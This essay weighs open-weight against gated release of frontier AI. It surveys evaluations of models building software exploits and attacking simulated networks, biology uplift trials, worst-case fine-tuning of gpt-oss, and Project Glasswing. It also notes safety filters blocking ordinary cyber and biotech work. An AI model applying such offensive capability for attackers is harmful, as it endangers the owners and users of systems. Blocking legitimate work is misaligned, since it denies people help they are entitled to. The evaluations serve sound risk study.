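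Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained its model to get better at finding software flaws. Z.ai evidently saw some value in restricting access to it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a licence that permits almost any use. The delay gave those partners a little time to prepare.

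### Evidence from computer security

An attacker who finds a flaw in software still has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the target do something its owner never intended. Building good exploits used to require rare skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. Epoch AI combines many security tests into one index, and found that the model scored much higher than earlier ones. Some older tests had obscured this difference because leading models already scored close to the maximum. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

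GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months later. According to Vonk's summary of the Anthropic report, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June, both scored zero.

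An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is better evidence for the first premise than the test scores, because nobody had told the model where the flaws were. But the supervisor was an expert, so the result doesn't show what a novice could have done.

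Anthropic sells gated access and competes with Z.ai, so it matters that others reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues cite an earlier assessment in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

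How dangerous a model looks depends on which part of an attack the test covers, because a model can be good at finding flaws long before it can exploit them. In June, two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI used a wider set of tests and placed GLM-5.2 below Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at roughly the level of Opus 4.6.

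Kimi K3 gave a more reassuring result in July. A joint assessment by the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested it on ExploitBench, where the most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability. Kimi K3 is almost nine times as large as GLM-5.3, so neither size nor general ability is a reliable guide to this skill.

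The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, poorly defended systems.

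That reassurance lasted about four months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3's successor, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's restricted June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. So tests can support releasing one open model without showing that the next will be safe to publish.

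### Few attacks so far

These results show what models can do when researchers direct them. Evidence that published weights have led to serious attacks is much weaker. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to an article by Nathan Lambert reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models.

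A month without a disaster is a reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it is too short a period to judge the risk of rare events. In the example's worse case, attackers succeed once a year on average and do $10 billion of damage each time. If successes are independent, about 92 per cent of months would pass without one. Attacks are also hard to attribute, because someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no record with its developer.

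Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reports that criminals use AI to write deceptive messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but sees no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws. Most criminals want easy money, Sanabria argues, and plenty of organisations haven't repaired flaws that are years old, so these attackers don't need a model that finds new ones. Sanabria nevertheless expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them.

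States attack for other reasons and are more patient. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells security services to the American government, cites reports that suspected Chinese actors used largely autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. A state can also train its own models, so restricting access to commercial models may not hinder it for long.

### Evidence from biology

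A computer can test an exploit in seconds, and the finished exploit is text. Biology is different because somebody has to obtain materials and work with living cells, which often die for reasons that are hard to diagnose. A model could help with the planning and the diagnosis, so researchers have tried to measure how much that helps.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at harmful biology, since attackers with the weights could attempt the same (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even after this training, the copy did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Zhang reports that other open models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as the copy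 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's researchers concluded that release could add somewhat to the biological capabilities of open models, and the company published the weights.

Tests of what a model knows don't show whether people can use that knowledge, so researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the question sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

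In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with leading models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted ordinary laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Only four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without them.

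This is an important null result, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (models made success less likely) to 2.62.

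The two trials suggest that models have improved novices' answers far more than their laboratory work. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so neither trial can establish how much help a novice would get today. Developers of closed models face the same uncertainty. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" build weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

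### Materials and practical skill

The laboratory trial supports the view that the real obstacles to biological attacks are materials and practical skill. On this view, better advice makes little difference to someone who can't get a pathogen or keep cells alive. Governments can also control materials, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Such controls work against attackers whatever model they use and don't restrict what students and doctors can ask.

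But the chances of getting past separate obstacles multiply, as in the earlier example of a five-step project. A model that raises an attacker's chance of doing the laboratory work from 1 to 10 per cent makes success ten times as likely, even if materials are as hard to get as before. If the attacker already had a 50 per cent chance of doing the work, a model could at most double the chance of success. So how much a model helps an attacker depends on how much room for improvement the laboratory work leaves and how much of that improvement the model can supply, even when materials are hard to get.

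Skilled people may be the greater concern. A trained biologist who lacks expertise in one area already has the practical skill that the trial's novices were missing, and might benefit more from a model's advice. Trials with novices can't measure that benefit.

Cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, don't require materials that can be controlled. An attacker needs a computer, a connection and a target, and can get all three legally. Controlling the model itself is therefore more valuable in computer security than in biology, though the damage from most cyberattacks is easier to repair.

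### Marginal risk

Attackers stopped by the gate could go back to whatever tools they had before, which the example leaves out. If those tools gave them the weaker model's 0.01 per cent chance, the gate around the stronger model would prevent $7.2 billion of losses instead of $8 billion. If someone else had already published a model that gave them a 0.08 per cent chance, the gate would prevent only $1.6 billion, less than its $2 billion cost.

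Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made this idea central to the debate. Under its framework, anyone who warns about open models should first specify the threat, establish how large it already is without open models, and consider existing defences. They should then present evidence of additional risk, and explain how easily society could defend against it and what remains uncertain. The paper applied these steps to published work on misuse and found that the research usually didn't establish how much risk open models added.

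It is reasonable to ask how much risk a release adds beyond that of existing models, and many warnings are weak on this point. The comparison favoured releasing gpt-oss, since other open models were already about as good. It counts much more heavily against releasing GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the exploit-building tasks from open-source projects and the better closed models were available only through gated access.

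The most serious reply is that small increments add up. Suppose each new open model raises q by 10 per cent over the previous one. Every developer could truthfully claim that its release added little, yet after 24 releases q would be almost ten times its starting value, the same increase that reversed the verdict in the example. Measuring each release against the latest available model misses the total increase, because every release becomes the baseline for the next.

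Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2023, solves this problem, but a developer that withholds its model because of the total risk still can't undo what others have published. It would bear the whole burden of restraint and prevent only the last 10 per cent. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for one developer deciding alone, while a government deciding about a series of releases should look at the total. Zhang adds that comparisons of marginal risk depend on a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

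### The cost of running very large models

Lambert responded to the announcement of Mythos in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, arguing that few people could run such a model even if it were published. By his rough estimate, it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost around $10,000 a day. An attacker would also need the tools and software that let the model act effectively. Lambert expected publication to give the best attackers more powerful tools, but not to give a teenager with an internet connection the equivalent of a nuclear weapon.

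The cost of computing excludes casual attackers, but it is a weaker obstacle for criminals who expect to make money. If a day's computing costs $10,000 and a successful attack brings in $1 million, criminals break even on average when each day has a 1 per cent chance of success. States can spend far more than $10,000 a day.

The argument also assumes that building exploits will continue to require enormous models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos, yet it nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If running costs fell in proportion to size, GLM-5.3 would need about four chips and $400 a day. Real costs don't fall in exact proportion, but the difference is large enough that we can't rely on expense alone to keep such abilities scarce.

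Lambert's argument from history holds up better. Many people considered open models too dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, but the disasters they feared didn't follow. This is a good reason to distrust general alarm and ask for evidence about particular abilities. It doesn't show that every future model will be safe enough to publish, and Lambert doesn't claim that it does. He accepts that open image models have made it easy to create sexual images of people without their consent. He also concedes that cyberattacks are a more tangible danger than earlier ones, and that they might make releasing models above some level of ability "morally grey".

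He would monitor specific abilities and, if necessary, try to regulate them, instead of banning open models in general. He also objects to letting one private company determine the security of essential infrastructure. Open models close to Mythos's level would let outsiders judge the danger for themselves, and defenders could adapt them to protect their own systems.

### Raising the floor

Sceptics also argue that models mostly help beginners. A model makes a beginner an adequate programmer, for example, but helps an expert much less. If serious harm requires expertise, models will add many mediocre attackers but few dangerous ones.

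Where many would-be attackers have little skill, improving novices' chances of success can be more dangerous than improving experts' chances. Of the 1,000 attackers described earlier, the ten experts account for half a success a year, and doubling their chances would add another half. Raising the 990 novices' chances from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent would add about four and a half, although each novice would still fail 199 times out of 200.

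The objection is much stronger if novices can do only minor damage. The calculation uses the same H for every success, but a beginner who locks up a small firm's computers does far less harm than an expert who disables a power grid. For fraud and simple extortion, better models may mainly lead to more of the familiar crimes, which banks and police already know how to reduce. That would justify some spending on defence, but it wouldn't by itself justify keeping the best models from everyone else.

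GLM-5.3 also fits this picture poorly. The researcher who tested it on a browser was already an expert, and the model did a day's work with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. Someone with that advantage could pursue many targets at once. Models may therefore let experts attempt more attacks, even if the models never make them better at any single one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

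In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been mostly white, meaning beneficial, with some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that beforehand. If they could have been made at home from common materials, a few angry people could have destroyed any city.

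Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He attributes this vulnerability to weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

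If a single success is intolerable, expected loss is no longer the most useful measure. What matters is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, which is

1 − (1 − q)^N

when attempts are independent. With 1,000 attackers, the same gate has very different effects as q rises:

| Each attacker's chance of success | Chance of disaster in a year, no gate | With a gate that stops 80% |
|---|---|---|
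| 0.001% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 18% |
| 1% | more than 99.9% | 87% |

As capability rises, the gate becomes more valuable at first, then loses much of its value. At the highest level of capability, even a gate that stopped 99 per cent of attackers would leave about a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year, or 63 per cent over a decade. The stakes argument's conclusion that a gate's value rises with capability therefore fails at the highest level, where it seems strongest. An imperfect gate could still give people time to build other defences, but it couldn't be the main protection.

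No existing AI model is known to be a black ball. The strongest evidence of uplift comes from computer security, where people can usually repair the damage. Even so, an attack on hospitals or power supplies could kill many people. An engineered pandemic could come much closer to Bostrom's extreme, but the laboratory trial found little sign that 2025 models brought novices near it.

Bostrom considers several remedies, including holding back dangerous technologies and watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. He acknowledges that such surveillance could make tyranny easier to establish and harder to overthrow. A society protected this way would depend on the people running the surveillance even more than Fable 5's customers depended on Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

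## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The calculations in the last section varied only how much a model helps attackers. Defenders use models too, and every flaw they repair lowers an attacker's chance of success. If publishing a model helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers, the stakes argument is much weaker.

Researchers discuss this question in terms of the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally defines as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. In the debate over open models, the term usually refers to whether making a capability widely available helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings, including how much damage attacks do, and argues that finding ways to help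 defenders is more useful than asking which side is ahead. Someone deciding whether to publish a model likewise needs to know which way publication would shift the balance, even if attackers would stay ahead either way.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

A common measure of the balance between attackers and defenders is the ratio of their spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go round it, but a wall twice as long may close the border.

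They apply the same reasoning to software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers have found is

A × (1 − D ÷ N)

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The last column drops their model's assumption that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it.

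| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair all they find | If defenders repair one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 |

In the middle column, more searching helps attackers at first, because each side finds flaws that the other misses. Later, defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so attackers have few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expect it wherever defenders can eventually cover everything worth attacking.

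In the last column, attackers keep gaining. If defenders repair a share f of the flaws they find, attackers can use A × (1 − f × D ÷ N) flaws. This number starts to fall only if f is more than half, so better tools for finding flaws don't help defenders much unless repairs keep up.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries don't overlap more than chance would suggest. The first assumption makes defence look easier than it is, because in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The second makes defence look too hard, since two people using the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this kind of overlap favours defence. Defenders therefore get some benefit from having the same AI model as attackers.

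A head start is worth even more. Suppose a new model lets its users find 90 of the 100 flaws instead of 10, and defenders repair every flaw they find. If everyone gets the model, attackers can use nine flaws, as many as before. If only defenders get it, attackers can use one. But gated access may also exclude some defenders. If it excludes so many that defenders find only 40 flaws, attackers who find 10 can use six of those 10. Publishing a model that lets both sides find 95 would leave attackers with fewer than five. For software, then, the case for gated access depends on how many defenders get access and how many flaws they repair.

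### Publishing a flaw and publishing a pathogen

Computer security has a long tradition of openness. Researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details. AI researchers drew on this tradition in 2019 when debating whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that security's norms may not apply in other fields.

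Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. None of this is assured for a new way of making a virus. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work. Knowledge of how to build a weapon may also be useless for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

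Publishing a weakness helps defenders less when the weakness is hard to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Criminals have also used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of AI's misuse to exploit such social habits, and tentatively concluded that publication is less likely to improve security in AI than in computer security.

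Publishing a model also differs from publishing a flaw because the developer, unlike a researcher with one flaw, doesn't know whom to warn. The model can find thousands of flaws, and the developer doesn't know which ones its users will discover, so it can't ask the right people to repair them before release. Z.ai partly made up for this by giving its security partners two weeks' lead time before it released GLM-5.3.

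### The July 2026 disagreement

The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. It predicts that open models will let many teams find and repair flaws, as open-source software did. It acknowledges that modified copies of a published model are difficult to trace, but says this doesn't justify a ban.

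In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. He worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, whereas defending against them would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compares that task with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Speed matters because infections multiply. If cases doubled every week, 100 infections would become about 100 million in 20 weeks.

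The letter's examples of defence come from cybersecurity, while Amodei's main example comes from biology, so they could both be right. The signatories' argument also assumes that attackers already have advanced AI. If only a gated model has some ability, and its access controls keep out most attackers, defenders don't need a public copy to keep up with them.

Defenders can also have "comparable" AI without open models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists four of the letter's first signatories (CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia) among the launch partners of Anthropic's programme for defenders. They had access to a model stronger than any open one, but they lacked a copy that they could run and adapt themselves and that nobody could withdraw. An Nvidia blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight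 AI* argues that such a copy matters because defenders who depend on other people's systems are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether a model helps defenders more than attackers. Such tests can measure how much the model helps someone build an attack or write a patch. But the balance also depends on how long a hospital takes to install the patch, which the tests can't measure.

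### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 about 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla, one of these organisations, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

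Progress was much slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. Human experts then checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious, and found that about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

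Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's public record of its findings and is unimpressed. In early November the record listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

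Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. The record also seems to miss some repairs. In September, Garrity found that it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12 per cent. In May, 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had been repaired. These counts cover different sets of flaws, but the repair rates are all far below one half, the level at which more searching starts to help defenders in the extended model. Mozilla, which repaired what it found, was well above one half.

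Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude considered 91.5 per cent critical or highly severe, while maintainers considered only 51.3 per cent so. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic's later scanning service. They rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic releases too few details for anyone to check.

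So far, the backlog hasn't led to a wave of attacks. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Todd cites VulnCheck's wider count in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*: attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers want flaws that are easy to reach and worth the effort, and most aren't. But these figures leave out unpublished flaws, including any that attackers found themselves.

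Glasswing provides evidence for both sides of the July disagreement. Gated access let defenders search for flaws first, but open-source maintainers have repaired only a small part of the flaws they found, and the head start shrinks as open models improve. Companies that scanned their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. A strong model in a few hands may therefore protect less software than a weaker one that every programmer can use. This is a reason to give many more defenders access, though it doesn't by itself require publishing weights. In October, Anthropic admitted in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that it had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

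### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did. A newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), also titled *PHP2Shell*, says that the flaws had been in the software for years and that AI helped researchers both to build working attacks and to test the fixes.

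News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Many operators took their websites offline as a precaution while they updated. Arghire describes "mass activity" by attackers soon after the patches were released, and notes that many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP. But SC Media UK reported that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers and nobody had reported mass exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because attackers can probe many servers without getting into most of them.

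Defenders did well here, but five days is too short to be sure because careful intruders can stay hidden for months. The researchers used models from companies that sell gated access, so the case shows that defenders can outpace attackers without open weights. It doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had been equally well equipped.

The danger can be greatest after a repair is published, because the repair shows attackers where the flaw was and a capable model can help them turn that knowledge into an attack. The number of remaining targets depends on how fast operators install the update. Suppose a million servers have a flaw. If operators update half of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, fewer than 1,000 are still vulnerable after ten days. If they update half each month, about 794,000 are. A model that writes repairs an hour sooner would make almost no difference to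 the slower group, but one that writes attacks sooner would put nearly all of those servers at risk.

Finding one flaw also tends to draw attention to others. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious PHP flaw that would not get an emergency fix.

### Defenders outside the gate

The same restrictions that slow attackers also slow many defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its publicly available models "block most cyber work". Hugging Face ran into such filters in July. A filter also interrupted the investor Ben Pouladian, who holds Nvidia shares, while he was writing an introduction to biotechnology. He wants companies to publish how often their filters stop ordinary work, but concedes that an open model is no better than a filter at distinguishing defenders from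 attackers.

Vetting solves this problem only for those who get in. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 new members, making roughly 200 in total, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. So at most about one in a thousand of them had access. Even members could lose it suddenly. About 100 security leaders signed a letter, quoted by The Next Web, complaining that the US government's June order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

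In October, Anthropic opened its programme to small hospitals, local utilities, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers. Todd reports that applicants to the broadest tier can expect an answer within a few days. That is quick enough for routine work, but a hospital already under attack could not wait that long, so it would have to apply in advance. The broadest tier also limits what its users can do. In a test of multi-stage attacks, it blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while the next tier, for organisations that test other people's defences, blocked none.

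Small organisations may lack the capacity to fix flaws more than they lack access to AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that even if AI could favour defence overall, organisations that are slow to invest will lose ground to better-equipped attackers. Small organisations get some protection from large suppliers, whose products update themselves, but they also run software of their own that nobody else will repair. A rural hospital with one technician can't do much with a list of 400 flaws, whether the list came from an open model or a gated one. Open weights would help the hospital mainly by letting others, such as a security firm, build a cheap service without anyone's approval.

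### Resilience instead of restriction

If repairs are in short supply, it may be better to put less effort into controlling models and more into making systems hard to damage. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right. But it expects open models to catch up within about a year, and argues that working on ever tighter restrictions takes time away from preparing. It recommends faster patching and systems that detect intruders by their suspicious behaviour, even when nobody knows which flaw they used. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect America's critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

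*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, similarly calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses, including stolen models and those that states train in secret. It is also useful when there is no attacker. For example, backups help a hospital recover from a flood, and better ventilation reduces the spread of ordinary flu.

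It is less clear that restriction takes resources away from resilience. The budget cut and the restrictions happened in the same year, but the Stimson essay doesn't show that one caused the other. A company that withholds a model spends mostly its own money. Glasswing also restricted access in order to gain time for repairs, though its main weakness was that too few repairs followed. Society may need restricted access to become resilient in time, but restriction alone only postpones the problem. How much each is worth depends on how long society takes to repair its weaknesses, which varies greatly between domains.

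### Different answers in different domains

Most of this variation depends on how quickly someone can make a fix, how quickly people install it, who pays, and whether a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Domain | Making a fix | Installing it | Who pays | Catastrophic if one attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a well-funded maker | Days or weeks | Often days, automatically | The maker | Rarely |
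| Neglected software and old equipment | Weeks, if anyone is responsible | Months, years or never | Volunteers and each operator | Sometimes, as with power supplies |
| Fraud and impersonation | No complete fix | As fast as habits change | Banks, firms and victims | No |
| Pandemic viruses | About a year at best | Months or years | Mostly governments | Yes |

For software with a well-funded maker, wide access probably favours defenders in the long run. The maker can search its code before releasing it, has a commercial reason to pay for repairs, and can send them to every user. A head start of a few months for defenders is still valuable, because a stronger model exposes old flaws all at once.

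Wide access probably helps attackers of neglected software more than defenders, at least for now. The people who would have to repair the software often wouldn't suffer from an attack. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use without paying for it, and an unrepaired flaw does the volunteer very little harm. Paying maintainers and replacing old equipment would change the balance more than publishing or withholding another model.

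Models became good enough for fraud some time ago, so restricting newer ones would do little to stop fake letters or cloned voices. Tools that detect AI-generated material help, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Banks can still delay suspicious payments, and companies can call the requester back before transferring money. These precautions take time, but they limit the damage, and society can learn from one fraud before the next.

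Pandemic viruses give the clearest case for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Giving defenders a better model may not offset that advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. A vaccine would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it. The main uncertainty is how much models help with laboratory work, where the 2025 trial found no clear benefit for novices. If that help becomes substantial, defenders would need protection in place before the model's release, because they might not be able to catch up afterwards.

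## How long a gate holds

If defenders need protection in place before a dangerous ability spreads, the value of a gate depends on how much time it gives them. A developer can withhold only its own model. Other companies can train one with the same ability, and once any of them publishes the weights, anyone can get it. For building exploits, the gap was about four months, from the gated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August.

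### How capability spreads

The most direct route is for another developer to train a similar model. The basic techniques are well known, and using them gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, expresses a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. If both rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, matching it t years later would cost

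$100 million ÷ 2^(t/2 + t/0.75)

or about $28 million after one year and $2.2 million after three.

Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. Together, these effects explain how an ability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. At the rates above, a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader would match the leader's current model in about 22 months, but by then the leader could have trained a much better one. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. Interconnects AI describes a similar pattern in today's market, where closed models keep making new tasks possible and open models then make those tasks cheap.

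Smaller developers can catch up with the leaders when performance approaches a ceiling, as it did years ago in reading handwritten digits. This saturation favours open models for ordinary work. But for misuse, the leaders' progress may not matter, because an attacker who needs a certain level of skill can use it as soon as an open model provides it, however far ahead the best closed model is by then.

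Researchers measure lags much shorter than 22 months, so followers must have larger budgets than in this example, better methods or some help from the leaders' models. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, provides such help. A gate limits distillation because filters withhold answers on dangerous subjects and outsiders have few chances to copy a model with only 50 customers. But a follower's model can learn general programming skill from harmless answers, and its developer can then train it further in security work.

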